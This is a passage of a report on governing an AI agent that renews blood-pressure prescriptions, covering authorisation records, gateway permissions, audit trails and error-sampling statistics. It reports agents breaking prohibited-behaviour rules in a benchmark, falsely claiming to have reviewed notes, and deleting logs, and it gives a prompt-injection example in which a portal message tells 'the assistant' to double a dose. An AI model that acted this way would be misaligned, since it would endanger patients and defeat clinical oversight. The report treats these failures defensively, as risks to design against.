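| Forbidden acts | Start, stop or substitute a drug; change a dose; refuse a request; advise on symptoms; close a reminder for an unfinished test; change its own limits. |
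| Fixed rules and model | Fixed rules check the drug, dose, dates and results. The language model reads notes and replies, and can stop a renewal but never approve one. |
| Data and tools | Read prescriptions, dispensing history, diagnoses, readings, results, visit notes, phone notes and portal messages. Stop if any source is unavailable. Write only this type of order and set messages. |
| Daily limit | 60 releases across all clinics. Further requests go to the approval queue. |
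| Evidence | Retrospective test and silent running. Then 3,000 renewals under A2, which second reviewers checked against the full chart and found no wrong orders: an error rate below 0.1%, or about 0.35% if errors cluster by clinic. All 300 test cases with a reason to stop reached a human. |
| Remaining risks | Symptoms that the patient does not report; inaccurate blood pressure readings; harm too rare to appear in 3,000 cases. |
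| Escalation | To the duty nurse at the patient's clinic, who must accept the case within four working hours, then to the on-call clinician. Same day if fewer than three days of tablets remain. For chest pain, fainting or facial swelling, send set emergency advice and alert the nurse at once. |
| Patient notice | "Our automated system renewed your lisinopril. No clinician checked this request. Please call the clinic if you feel unwell or would like a clinician to handle your renewals." |
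| Owner | The medical director for primary care, by name, with a named deputy. |
| Approvers | The medical director, chief pharmacist, nursing lead, clinical safety officer, informatics lead and chief executive. |
| Software version | Agent 2.3, with the exact version of the language model, prompts and rules. |
| Dates | From 1 February to 31 July 2027, with no automatic extension. |
| Suspension | Stop after any software change, delayed data feed, serious harm or audit result below the agreed threshold, or if the owner's post or the duty nurse's shift is vacant. Any clinician or pharmacist may pause the agent. Only the owner and the clinical safety officer, acting together, may restart it. Requests go to the approval queue meanwhile. Staff test the pause every three months. |

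The 61-year-old patient meets every numerical condition in this record, but her phone call about dizziness excludes her. The agent sends the receptionist's original note to the duty nurse with the request, and the nurse has time to call the patient before her tablets run out. If the model misses the note, the set question about symptoms gives the clinics a second chance to learn of the dizziness.

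The agent checks for new symptoms reported since the last renewal, so that no phone call is missed. If the period were fixed at 90 days, and a patient skipped some tablets and didn't ask for her refill until day 100, the agent would ignore a fall she had reported on day 5.

The authorisation should include an opt-out tick box for "clinician renewals only", which takes almost no effort to add. A patient's own clinician may want to see each request because of something that never reached the chart, such as a fall on the stairs.

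Patient notices need more care than they usually get. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* suggests telling patients that "An AI-supported tool helped check part of the information, but I reviewed it". This wording works well at A2 but would be false at A3, so the notice in the record states that no clinician checked the request. Some patients will object, and Liu and Liu argue that they need a way to withdraw that does not depend on the agent. A phone number answered by a person would meet that condition.

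Six months is short compared with a patient group direction, which can run for up to three years, but an untried agent warrants an earlier review. There will also be more pressure to raise the limits than to lower them. PHTI's *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026), from a US institute that evaluates health technology, argues that realising the full value of clinical AI requires progress towards supervised and then full autonomy. An expiry date means that anyone who wants the agent to keep its authority, or be given more, must make the case again with fresh results.

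### Who should sign

Signatures mean little if everyone on a committee assumes that someone else read the document. Each approver should therefore vouch for one thing that they are in a position to know:

- The medical director confirms that the clinical limits are sound.
- The chief pharmacist confirms the drug, its interactions and the quantity.
- The nursing lead confirms that duty nurses can take the escalated cases.
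- The clinical safety officer confirms that the hazard log is complete and the remaining risk is acceptable.
- The informatics lead confirms that the agent's access matches the record.
- The chief executive accepts responsibility for the organisation.

*Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* recommends a similar committee that also includes legal or compliance staff. Their advice matters before anyone signs, because a hospital cannot authorise what licensing law forbids. At least one approver should not manage a budget that benefits from faster renewals.

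The vendor should not be an approver. It should provide its test results and promise in the contract to give notice of every change. Clinics may have to insist on both before they buy. Arora et al. cite a survey of 30 deployed agents from various industries, in which 25 disclosed no internal safety evaluation and 23 had no third-party testing.

### Matching the effort to the risk

An agent that books meeting rooms does not need a record this long. For a tool that only summarises charts, half a page might be enough to cover the tool's purpose, data sources, version, known weaknesses and owner. The record for an A2 agent also needs to list the acts the agent may take only with approval and those it is forbidden to take, give an escalation route, and include evidence that reviewers catch the agent's errors. Agents at A3 and above need the full record.

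A tool's level should not be the only guide to how full its record must be, because even an A0 tool can cause serious harm. The third step of the June paper's method is a reasonable way to correct for this. A tool needs a fuller record, whatever its level, if an error could be severe, hard to reverse or concentrated in one group of patients.

*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* is more cautious. It allows an agent to read charts without human approval and to submit some low-risk insurance requests under periodic institutional review, but it requires explicit approval for every clinical order. A hospital following this scheme could still use the record above, but it would move the release of renewals to the approval-only field and keep the agent at A2.

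Large systems also have to avoid sending everything to one committee. Nabile Safdar, chief AI officer at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, warns in Becker's Hospital Review's *Emory's AI chief ready for agents* that a single committee can become a choke point. Emory lets departments and specialties run their own AI governance and sends a decision higher when certain triggers appear, including agentic behaviour and patient-facing autonomy. The renewal agent would be sent higher because it meets both triggers. The chatbots that Emory uses to remind patients to fill their prescriptions after discharge presumably would be too, though their record could be much shorter.

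### What a small hospital could do

A small hospital will not have six senior people free to study one agent, but it probably has a medicines committee that already approves standing orders. That committee could take responsibility for the record, with help from whoever runs the IT. RDaSH, an NHS trust in northern England, meets DCB0160 partly by using its existing risk procedures and governance wherever practical. One person can hold several of the approvers' roles, as long as the owner is never the only signatory. Neighbouring hospitals could share a clinical safety officer and a set of templates.

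A sensible first step is to take an inventory. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* suggests listing every tool that sends, submits, updates or schedules anything without a person approving each action, because hospitals often acquire such tools without thinking of them as agents. For each tool, the hospital can record what it is allowed to access or change, who owns it and how to switch it off. Two people could probably do this in a few weeks, and they may well find a tool with no owner.

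A3 authority is harder for a small hospital to justify. A hospital with four eligible renewals a day would need 750 working days, or about three years, to collect 3,000 cases, and the vendor would have replaced the software several times by then. The hospital could pool cases with others that run the same version, but it would still have to test the agent on its own records. For most small hospitals, the realistic choice is an A2 agent that gathers the results and prepares the order.

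Where there are too few clinicians to approve renewals promptly, that choice also has a drawback. Liu and Liu accept that narrowing an agent's authority can harm patients who have no realistic alternative, but they do not think scarcity justifies unrestricted autonomy. They advise matching the agent's scope to the staff who can step in. If the agent escalated 28% of requests, as Doctronic's did in Utah, 15 requests a day would give the duty nurse about four cases to handle. A hospital whose nurse can manage only two should halve the number of requests it sends to the agent.

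## How written limits become system permissions

The authorisation record for lisinopril renewals is a document, so it cannot stop software from sending an order. Someone at the clinics has to turn each limit into a setting that the record system enforces. Pasting the limits into the agent's prompt, the standing instructions that its language model reads before every task, is quicker but provides much weaker control.

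### Why an instruction is not a boundary

A language model generates its next step from all the text it is given, including its instructions, chart notes and patients' messages. An instruction to renew only lisinopril at an unchanged dose makes a dose change less likely, but the agent's login can still place the order. If the record system enforces the limit, it rejects the order regardless of the model's output.

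Models often break rules that get in the way of a goal. CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* cites a 2025 benchmark that gave 12 language models multi-step tasks and prohibited certain behaviour. Violation rates ranged from 0.0% to 62.8%, and most of the models were at 25% or above. Newer models may break rules less often, but even at a 1% violation rate, an agent handling 200 requests a day would break a rule in two of them.

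Other people can also mislead an obedient model. In a prompt injection, the model treats text in a document or message as an instruction. A patient might paste into a portal message a line from the internet that tells "the assistant" to double the quantity. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber security agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, gives an example involving an insider. An employee asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to.

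Clinics should still write the limits into the prompt, since an agent given them will attempt fewer forbidden orders. They should also test how well the agent follows those limits. CHAI recommends counting a task as successful only if every step followed the rules, so an agent that renewed the right prescription after browsing another patient's chart would fail.

### Controls on a single renewal

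An agent needs its own identity in the record system. If it runs under a clinician's login, the record will show that she signed orders she never saw, and the agent will be able to do everything she can, including prescribing opioids. Under the joint guidance, each agent should have its own identity and cryptographic keys, and anything outside a registry of approved agents should have no access. The clinics' registry would list Agent 2.3 and its owner. If the vendor installed version 2.4, the entry would no longer match and the agent would stop until someone approved the change. This works less well when the vendor hosts the language model, because the vendor could change the model without changing its name.

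The system also has to record whom the agent acts for. CoSAI, an industry coalition, recommends access tokens that preserve the identities of both the agent and the user, according to ADAPT's *Agentic AI will break security models built for human users*. At A2, the user is the clinician who approves the order. At A3, no clinician has seen the case, so the token should name the medical director who owns the standing authorisation. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that connects agents to tools and data, is moving towards identifying the program that makes a request, but not the person behind it. According to AAIF, MCP's maintainers planned a July 2026 version in which every request carries the identity of the client software.

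Many record systems can limit which types of data outside software reads and writes. They use FHIR, a standard that divides a health record into types such as Observation (blood pressures and laboratory results) and MedicationRequest (prescriptions). In a companion standard, SMART on FHIR, each permission is a short code called a scope. The scope `patient/Observation.rs` lets software read (r) and search (s) one patient's observations. Adding c, u or d would let it create, update or delete them. An agent at A0 or A1 needs only r and s. *Understanding AI Standards in Health IT*, a US government page, advises implementers to define which types of data an AI system will use.

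Scopes are too coarse to express the whole authorisation. Permission to create a MedicationRequest normally covers every drug and dose, so an agent that can renew lisinopril could also order morphine. The prefix of a scope determines which patients it covers. `patient/` restricts the software to one patient, but an agent that works overnight with nobody logged in would typically have a `system/` scope, which can cover everyone. If the clinics have 60,000 patients and 200 request refills on a given day, a scope covering all patients gives the agent access to 300 charts for each one it needs.

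The clinics can close these gaps with a gateway, an ordinary program between the agent and the record system that holds the only key for writing orders. When the agent asks to renew the woman's lisinopril, the gateway:

1. checks the agent's identity and version, and whether the authorisation is still in force
2. confirms that this patient has an open refill request
3. reads her last signed prescription, her blood pressure and her blood results directly from the record
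4. compares them, and the proposed order, with the written limits
5. checks that the day's total is below 60 and that this request has not already produced an order
6. sends the order to the pharmacy or puts it in the approval queue.

The third step is easy to get wrong. If the gateway accepted the potassium result from the agent's message, it would approve the order even if the model had made up a normal value.

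The same gateway can limit an agent to A2. FHIR distinguishes draft prescriptions from active ones, so the gateway can accept drafts from the agent and refuse active orders until a clinician approves them. *MCP Guardrail Patterns for Healthcare AI* demonstrates a similar control on a test server, which returns an error when an agent tries to write clinical data without human review. The proof of review has to come from the clinician's own login, because an agent that could supply it could approve its own orders.

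Credentials should expire quickly. If someone copies a permanent key from a settings file, it works until the clinics notice the theft. A credential that lasts ten minutes and covers one patient limits how long a thief has access and to whose chart. If the patient answers a question about dizziness the next morning, the agent has to request a new credential and the gateway repeats its checks. The delay is small, and the repeat checks are useful because a new potassium result may have arrived overnight.

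### When one agent calls another

The renewal agent may hand part of its work to another agent, such as one that reads free-text notes. The note reader needs permission to read the notes but not to release orders. Security engineers call narrowing permissions in this way "attenuation".

OAuth, the access standard on which SMART on FHIR builds, handles such chains awkwardly. It gives software a token that lists what the software may do, and the list stays fixed while the token lasts. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, propose storing permissions as relations, such as "Bob has delegated to agent1", which the system looks up at every request. An agent may then open a file only if two conditions hold:

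- A chain of valid delegations leads to the agent from a person who may open the file herself.
- The agent has an active session in the part of the organisation to which the file belongs, or in a larger part that contains it.

In one example, Bob may view an engineering folder and delegates to agent1 for one hour. Agent1 has a session in the engineering department, so it may view the folder too. It loses access when the hour ends or someone removes the session, and nobody has to change the folder's settings.

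At the clinics, the chain could start with the medical director, assuming she may prescribe for all their patients. She delegates to the renewal agent until 31 July 2027, and the renewal agent gives the note reader read-only access for ten minutes. If the note reader tries to open a chart at a hospital outside the scheme, the request fails because it has no session there. If it tries to release an order, the request fails because its access is read-only. If the director resigns and the clinics close her account, the whole chain fails immediately, in line with the rule that the agent stops when its owner's post is vacant.

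A delegation can also limit how many times it can be passed on. A limit of one would let the renewal agent call the note reader but stop the note reader from calling anything else. Other delegations might be valid only on the clinics' own network, or only if several people have approved them.

Ibrahim and Li prove that, under stated assumptions, an agent can gain access only through such a chain and session, and that people's existing permissions do not change. The proof does not guarantee that each delegation is narrow enough. In their core rules, the link from a person to an agent does not specify a particular act, so the clinics would have to add the read-only condition themselves. They would also have to define "narrower", which Ibrahim and Li leave to each field. Permission to read a prescription is clearly narrower than permission to write one, but it is less clear whether permission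 to renew any blood-pressure drug for 30 days is narrower than permission to renew lisinopril for a year.

Checking every request should not slow the clinics down. In tests on synthetic data modelled on Google Drive and Slack, the median check took less than 7 milliseconds with nearly 800,000 relations. Average times roughly doubled in the larger tests. At that median, a hundred checks would add less than a second to a renewal. The tests did not use health records, whose access rules have more exceptions than those for shared folders.

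### CHAI's Best Practice Guide

MCP and a second open standard, Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets agents pass work to one another, come from outside healthcare. According to CHAI (2026), they do not carry the clinical context or accountability that a hospital needs. CHAI's *Best Practice Guide – Agentic AI*, released on 29 July, therefore proposes healthcare extensions to both. The health systems, universities and software companies that worked on the guide organised it around problems instead of prescribing one technical design, because they expect the technology to change faster than the principles.

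One extension would attach the data's permitted purpose and the scope of the patient's consent to every tool call and every handover between agents. The renewal agent could pass the woman's blood pressure readings to the note reader, labelled for use only in her treatment. If an analytics agent later received the readings with a request to study refill habits, it would have to decline unless she had consented to that use.

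A label protects the patient only if the next agent obeys it, and agents may not follow instructions. A gateway that reads the label and blocks any transfer it prohibits would be more reliable. The gateway should also check the patient's current consent, which may have changed since the label was written.

The guide also requires an authenticated human attestation before an agent's output enters the health record. This fits A2 well but is hard to reconcile with A3, because a renewal order is agent output that nobody attests to in advance. The medical director's signed authorisation covers renewals as a class, but calling it an attestation stretches the word, since she has not reviewed any of the orders. A health system that grants A3 should probably accept that it is departing from CHAI's advice and record its reasons.

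The record must clearly mark which data points the agent added or changed, whatever a clinician attests to. If the agent writes "no new symptoms" in the chart, the next reader can then see that software wrote it and check it. Marking does little about omissions, though. Every sentence in the summary that left out the phone call about dizziness could be correctly marked, and the reader would still not know about the call.

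To choose safety measures, CHAI suggests asking clinicians how they would supervise a staff member doing the same job. A senior nurse might read a new colleague's first twenty renewals and then a few each week. Clinicians should also ask what the agent could get wrong that a person almost certainly would not. For example, the agent might carry on silently when it finds an empty potassium field, whereas a nurse would probably say something. The rule for voice agents is stricter. A clinical red flag must always lead to escalation, and nobody may tune that response to improve other results. A manager could shorten the agent's greeting but could not reduce calls to the duty nurse by raising the threshold for escalating chest pain.

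The guide's most useful advice may be that many workflows should not be agents. Fixed, validated routines, which it calls "skills", often do the job better, and needless autonomy adds cost and clutter. CHAI notes elsewhere that a workflow people can fully specify in advance is narrower and easier to monitor. Most of a lisinopril renewal can be specified this way, which supports the division of work in the authorisation record. The joint cyber guidance goes further and suggests reducing or eliminating low-value processes where possible. Writing one-year prescriptions for stable patients would eliminate many of the 200 daily requests, but it would also leave fewer chances to notice that a patient feels dizzy.

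The guide is a consensus among its contributors, which is weaker evidence than a trial. Several contributors also sell healthcare software, but this makes the guide's warning against unnecessary agents more credible, because the warning runs against their commercial interest. They found it hard to decide where human oversight should replace autonomy and knew of no accepted gold standard for evaluating agents.

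### Agents that staff build themselves

All these controls depend on the institution knowing which agents it has. CHAI reports that staff at one health system had used approved low-code tools, which require little programming, to build about three times as many agents as there were use cases that had passed formal review. The ratio doesn't show how many agents went unreviewed, because one use case may cover several agents and some agents may have been abandoned experiments. But the committee probably could not have known what all of them did.

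Singapore has encouraged staff to build agents on a much larger scale. *Singapore Empowers Public Healthcare Professionals with Sector-Wide Agentic AI Platform* describes AgentSea, which Synapxe, the national health technology agency, developed with Amazon Web Services. Staff describe an agent in ordinary language and the platform builds it. They created the first 12,000 agents in just over two months and shared over 300 of them for colleagues to reuse. A cardiologist at the National Heart Centre built one that reviews histories and flags relevant details before complex consultations. He found its output accurate when he tested it on the platform, but he still verifies the output and makes his own assessment.

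The published controls are approved tools and connectors, audit logging, monitoring, and safeguards against sharing sensitive data externally. Approving connectors is sensible because nobody could examine every agent closely. At an hour each, 12,000 reviews would take one person more than six years. If the approved connectors only read data, no staff-built agent can place an order, even if its author instructs it to. The announcement does not specify which connectors can write to patient records, or whether anyone reviews an agent before colleagues can reuse it.

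A read-only agent can still influence care. Synapxe is exploring a more complex agent for clinical operations that would help with tasks such as medication calculations. If that agent used the wrong formula, it could mislead a whole department without writing to the record. A health system could leave private, read-only agents largely alone and require a review before an author shares one or connects it to a tool that can write. Reviewing 300 shared agents for an hour each would take one reviewer about two months, which is manageable.

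### What the cyber agencies ask

The six agencies' guidance, published on 1 May 2026, is stricter than most clinical frameworks. The agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and to require human approval before any high-impact action. Taken literally, the first condition would exclude nearly every agent that opens a patient's chart, even to write an A0 summary. The guidance is not law, and the agencies wrote it for government, critical infrastructure and industry in general. But a hospital that uses clinical agents should explain why its controls justify an exception.

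The agencies' advice on privileges starts from least privilege, the principle that a system should have only the access its task needs. In one of their scenarios, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only at launch. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's access and approves payments. The audit logs look normal because the changes appear to come from a trusted agent. A hospital could suffer the same kind of attack through an appointment tool connected to its renewal agent.

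To prevent this, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners ask organisations to:

- limit each agent to the exact data, operations and period that its task requires
- check identity and authorisation at every request, because an old approval may no longer be valid
- issue credentials for high-impact actions only at the moment of need
- prevent agents from changing their own privileges, and from delegating without approval, an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants
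- let system designers or operators, never the agent, decide when a human must approve.

The lisinopril record is consistent with the last request, because the language model can send a case to a person but cannot exempt any case from review. If a drug renewal counts as high-impact, the record does not meet the separate demand for prior approval. The agencies suggest classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Renewing an unchanged dose of lisinopril for a recently tested patient would rank fairly low on that scale, and renewing a blood thinner would rank much higher.

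### Permissions for the renewal agent

The guidance also recommends separating agents by function. The clinics could split the renewal agent into three parts, each with its own identity and with access to only one patient at a time. The language model would then have no permission to write prescriptions.

| Part | May read | May create | Main scopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note reader (language model) | Visit notes, phone notes, portal messages and replies | A task for the duty nurse, with the passage that caused concern | `DocumentReference.rs`, `Communication.rs`, `Task.c` |
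| Order service (fixed rules) | Prescriptions, dispensing history, diagnoses, visits, readings and results | Lisinopril renewals within the limits; drafts of other orders | `MedicationRequest.crs`, `MedicationDispense.rs`, `Condition.rs`, `Encounter.rs`, `Observation.rs`, `ServiceRequest.c` |
| Message service (fixed rules) | Nothing | Approved messages, which it selects by number | `Communication.c` |

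None of the three parts can update or delete anything, so the agent cannot alter an existing prescription or close a reminder for an unfinished test. The gateway rejects a new order for a different dose. It also stores the limits, so the agent cannot change them. The message service cannot write free text, so it cannot improvise advice about symptoms.

The order service also needs confirmation that the note reader has finished. If it treated no response as clearance, it would clear every patient whenever the note reader crashed. The note reader should therefore return a list of the notes it has read, and the gateway should compare that list with the notes on file before releasing anything.

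Before launch, the clinics' IT staff should use the agent's own credentials to try actions on test patients that the record forbids. They could try to raise a dose to 20 mg, order a potassium supplement, open the chart of a patient with no refill request, send a 61st renewal and reuse yesterday's credential. Every attempt should fail. The tests would probably take an afternoon, and staff should repeat them after each change to the agent or the record system.

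### Wrong decisions inside the limits

Suppose the receptionist had written "pt rang, woozy getting up" and the note reader had not recognised this as dizziness. The woman feels better this week, so she answers no to the set question about symptoms. Her age, dose, blood pressure and test results all meet the limits, so the gateway releases the order. Every control has worked as designed, because permissions restrict which acts an agent can perform and the clinics had authorised this one.

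Permissions that are too narrow can cause the same mistake. One clinic may store phone notes under a data type that the note reader has no scope to search. Some record systems omit restricted data without reporting an error, so the agent would receive an empty list and assume the chart had no phone notes. The gateway's comparison would catch this only if the gateway could see that data type. The clinics should place a test patient with a worrying phone note at each of the twelve sites and confirm that the note reaches the duty nurse.

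A permission also cannot make the agent act. If the order service fails over a weekend, nothing forbidden happens, but a patient may run out of tablets. The clinics need a timer outside the agent that alerts the duty nurse when a request has gone unanswered for too long.

The gateway will also enforce a mistaken limit as strictly as a correct one. If someone types 6.0 instead of 5.0 as the highest acceptable potassium, the agent could renew lisinopril for patients the drug might harm, at up to 60 releases a day across all twelve clinics. A second person, preferably a pharmacist, should check each gateway rule against the signed record before the rule takes effect.

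## How delegated acts are audited and authority is withdrawn

Suppose the agent releases the woman's lisinopril despite the phone note, and nine days later she falls and breaks her wrist. The note reader may never have opened the receptionist's note, may have opened it but failed to identify "woozy" as dizziness, or may have flagged a concern that the order service failed to act on. A missing permission, a model error and a broken rule need different repairs, but all three result in the same order at the pharmacy. An auditor can tell them apart only if the clinics kept the right records at the time.

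### Reconstructing one renewal

| What the auditor needs | Where to look | What she finds |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation in force | Signed record; the gateway's rules on that date | Lisinopril record of 1 February 2027, potassium limit 5.0 |
| Software version | Provenance; AuditEvent for the installation | Agent 2.3, with its model and prompts |
| Data seen | AuditEvents for each read; inputs listed in Provenance | Readings, results and four visit notes, but no phone note |
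| Tools called | Gateway log; AuditEvents | One search of visit notes, one order sent |
| Output | Provenance; the order itself | Lisinopril 10 mg, 90 tablets |
| Human approval | AuditEvent under a clinician's own login | None, because the agent acted at A3 |
| Patient outcome | Dispensing, clinic and hospital records | Tablets collected, fall on day nine |

The list of data seen shows that the note reader never opened the phone note, so the clinics should check its permissions before they blame the model.

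An AuditEvent is a FHIR record that logs who did what, where, when and why, and the "who" can be software. HL7, the standards body that maintains FHIR, includes access decisions, software installation and changes to policy rules among the events to log. If someone typed 6.0 instead of 5.0 as the potassium limit, an AuditEvent could show which account made the change and when. Servers generally would not let anyone update or delete these entries. HL7 expects access to be limited mostly to security, privacy and system administrators, so the clinics would have to arrange access for the clinicians who audit renewals.

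Provenance describes how a piece of information reached its current state, for example whether someone created it from scratch or took it from elsewhere. HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR*, a draft guide, adds a version for AI that records the model, its input and its output. The draft requires a label on everything that AI has influenced, but Provenance is optional unless a stricter local rule requires it. A label on the lisinopril order would show that AI was involved, but not which notes the agent had read. The clinics should make Provenance compulsory for every order the agent writes.

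Neither format includes the signed authorisation or a record of the patient's fall, so the auditor has to link both to the order herself. She also needs the data as they stood on the day, because a laboratory may have corrected the potassium result since. At A2, the clinics should keep the agent's draft as well as the signed order so that she can see what the clinician corrected.

CHAI suggests measuring trace coverage, the share of sessions with a complete record from the first request to the final state. The paper it cites does not support any particular target. For an agent that releases prescriptions, the clinics could reasonably require 100% coverage by setting the gateway to send an order only after it has saved the log.

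### Why the agent's own explanation is weak evidence

A gateway's log of the documents an agent opened before renewing a prescription is better evidence than the agent's own explanation, because the model did not write the log. Asking the agent would be quicker, but a language model generates an explanation in the same way as any other text, so it may not match what the software did, as the false claims in PatientAgentBench showed. The agent might say that it had reviewed all recent notes and found no symptoms, even if it had not opened them all.

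An explanation can still provide a lead. If the agent's working notes include "feels woozy, probably tired", the auditor learns that the model received the information and misjudged it. She learns very little if the notes don't mention the call, because the model may have read it and left it out. One recurring question in CHAI's work group was what to record so that an agent's reasoning can be traced.

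A better test is to rerun the case in a copy of the record system with one detail changed. The auditor could replace "woozy" with "dizzy", or move the phone note to a place the agent can search, and see whether the agent now stops. She should run each version several times, because the same input can produce different decisions.

### Choosing which renewals to check

A random sample is the only part of an audit that gives a fair estimate of the overall error rate, but it will contain few of the cases most likely to hurt someone. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that publishes guidance on AI, treats high stakes and poor reversibility as reasons to monitor an agent more closely. For the renewal agent, that means extra checks on patients close to the limits. The clinics' weekly plan might look like this:

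| Cases | Number a week | What reviewers look for |
|---|---|---|
| Random releases | 50 | The overall error rate |
| Releases to patients close to a limit, such as a potassium of 4.9 | 10 | Harm that a small error could cause |
| Escalated requests | 10 | Whether the agent needed to escalate, and how long the patient waited |
| Releases followed within 30 days by a fall, a hospital visit or a change of dose | All | Warnings that the agent missed |
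| Test patients with a reason to stop | 12, one per clinic | Whether the case reaches the duty nurse |

Reviewers should judge each case from the full chart before they see what the agent did. The overall error rate must exclude results from the extra cases, which would inflate it.

CHAI's framework for voice agents sorts escalations into those that policy requires, those that safety or uncertainty justifies, and rescues, in which the agent escalates a task it should have managed. Only rescues count as failures. A manager who sees only the total number of escalations may push to reduce it and lose some that protect patients.

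Cases that the agent should have escalated are harder to find because it has filed them as ordinary releases. CHAI includes errors of omission among its measures but gives no benchmark for them. One inexpensive method is to search the notes behind the week's releases for words such as "dizzy", "woozy" and "fell". A second language model could also screen every release. In one study that CHAI cites, from outside healthcare, such models identified 95% of the errors that human annotators had marked. The clinics would have to give the second model the chart, because the agent's own log would not include a phone note that the agent never opened.

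Reviewers should also directly compare an agent's error rates across groups of patients. One of CHAI's fairness measures takes the share of an agent's positive decisions that were right in each group and divides the lower share by the higher. When errors are rare, this ratio can hide large relative differences in error rates. If 99.5% of releases are right for English speakers and 98% for Spanish speakers, the ratio is 0.985, which looks almost perfect, but the error rate is four times as high for Spanish speakers (2% compared with 0.5%).

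Small groups need extra samples too. A group that makes up a tenth of the patients contributes about five cases to each random sample, or 130 over the six-month authorisation. At an error rate of 2%, reviewers would expect only two or three errors among them. Escalation rates and waiting times are easier to compare between groups because they don't require chart review. If the agent escalates Spanish speakers' cases twice as often as other patients', Spanish speakers may wait longer for their tablets even though every release is correct.

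### How quickly fifty cases reveal a problem

The agent releases about 40 renewals a day, or 200 in a working week, and reviewers check 50 of them at random. Suppose the true error rate rises from 0.5% to 2%. The expected number of errors in the sample rises from one every four weeks to one a week, which is hard to notice without a rule. A simple rule is to raise an alarm when a week's sample contains two or more errors. If p is the error rate and the cases are independent, the chance of an alarm in any week is:

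1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰ − 50p(1 − p)⁴⁹

The chance of an alarm in any week is 2.6% when p is 0.5% and 26.4% when p is 2%. After p rises to 2%, the alarm therefore takes 3.8 weeks on average to go off (1 ÷ 0.264), and the clinics would need ten weeks for a 95% chance of an alarm. If p stays at 0.5%, a false alarm occurs about once every 38 weeks, so the chance of at least one during the six-month authorisation is roughly even.

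| Errors that raise an alarm | False-alarm rate at 0.5% | Average wait at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 22.2% of weeks | 1.6 weeks |
| 2 or more | 2.6% of weeks | 3.8 weeks |
| 3 or more | 0.2% of weeks | 13 weeks |

At an error rate of 2%, the agent releases about four wrong renewals a week, so about 15 patients would receive a wrong renewal during an average wait and 40 during a ten-week wait. The clinics would have to accept that or check more cases, and they could not accept it for a drug that can kill within days.

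The calculation also assumes that the auditors spot every error in the sample. If they catch only 60%, a true rate of 2% looks like 1.2%, and the average wait grows to more than eight weeks. Planting errors in the sample would measure how many the auditors catch, as it does for the clinicians who approve orders.

An overall error rate of 2% can hide a much higher rate at one clinic. Eleven clinics at 0.5% and one at 18.5% average 2%, and one clinic's rate could easily rise that far if it changed where it stores phone notes. A random sample includes only about four cases from each clinic, so reviewers should look at where the errors occurred as well as how many there were. The weekly test patients would probably reveal this fault sooner.

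Approving the same 200 renewals at A2, at thirty seconds each, would take 100 minutes a week, as would reviewing 50 of them against the full chart at two minutes each. On these invented figures, letting the agent release lisinopril renewals saves the clinicians no time, though patients may get their tablets sooner. It would save time at higher volumes, because a sample of 50 is enough to detect the same rise just as quickly among 2,000 releases a week. Twelve clinics with one narrow authorisation may have too few renewals for A3 to be worthwhile.

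### What CHAI's framework measures

CHAI groups its measures for agents under usefulness, fairness, safety and cost. One measure, the Autonomy Index, is the share of a task's steps that an agent completes correctly, within its limits and without human help. Another tests whether users over-rely on the agent, partly by checking how often they accept errors that evaluators planted. When a task has no single correct sequence of steps, CHAI recommends comparing the agent's plan with expert review or a set of acceptable plans.

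The CHAI framework is more useful for choosing what to measure than for setting pass marks, because CHAI describes its benchmark values as reference points and many entries have no validated threshold. CHAI also discloses where support is weak. For the entry on patients who hang up on a voice agent, it cites a study of online health services between 1999 and 2002 and notes that the study did not measure abandoned calls. Other entries come from software engineering, law and building-site safety equipment.

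One version of CHAI's map of these measures marks 32 gaps and has no measures specific to how agents read health data or hand over to people and other agents. The woman's phone call was lost at those steps. Another version adds a category for delegated authority, which includes escalation triggers and drift in the agent's behaviour. Clinics that use the framework will still have to choose their own limits.

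### The Joint Commission's guidance and certification

The Joint Commission, a non-profit organisation that accredits US hospitals, published guidance with CHAI in September 2025. Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* covers AI tools in general. It recommends that health organisations:

- test each tool regularly and compare its outputs with known values
- check that it relies on current data
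- follow outcomes relevant to its use
- keep a dashboard
- report harm and persistent errors to their leaders and, where appropriate, the vendor.

Tools that drive clinical decisions need more frequent checks than tools that help with paperwork. An organisation should agree with its vendor on who monitors the tool, and should hear about updates that might require an unplanned check. The guidance leaves clinics to set the interval, sample size and acceptable error rate themselves, which is sensible for a document that covers everything from scheduling to diagnosis.

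The guidance recommends that organisations treat harm and near misses involving AI like any other patient safety event. They would record each event internally and share details, without naming patients or the hospital, with an independent body such as a Patient Safety Organization, which collects confidential reports from many providers. Reporting is voluntary, though regulated devices have a separate reporting route to the FDA. Sharing could help considerably in detecting rare faults. A clinic that sees one strange renewal may dismiss it. If nine clinics using Agent 2.3 reported the same problem, the independent body would suspect the software. This works only if busy staff send reports and include the software version.

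CHAI (2026) released eight detailed governance playbooks on 27 May 2026, after workshops and feedback from more than 100 healthcare organisations. Its lifecycle management playbook covers a tool from vetting to decommissioning, according to HIT Consultant (2026). Days later, the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification based on the same ideas. Organisations that the Joint Commission does not accredit may also apply, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*.

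The certificate covers an organisation's governance, not individual AI products or, as the law firm Hooper Lundy notes, appropriate uses for them. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey network, announced in July that it was the first health system to earn one. Reviewers examined its oversight, privacy safeguards, risk and bias processes, monitoring, staff training and openness with patients. The announcement includes no results for any tool. Patients can conclude from it that the network has a process for finding faults, but not that a particular agent is safe.

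### How hospitals review clinicians

The Joint Commission's approach to reviewing clinicians is older and in some ways more demanding. In a focused professional practice evaluation, a hospital closely examines a clinician's work for a limited time after she gains a new privilege or someone raises a concern. In ongoing professional practice evaluation, the hospital regularly collects data on each clinician and uses them to decide whether to continue, limit or withdraw her privileges.

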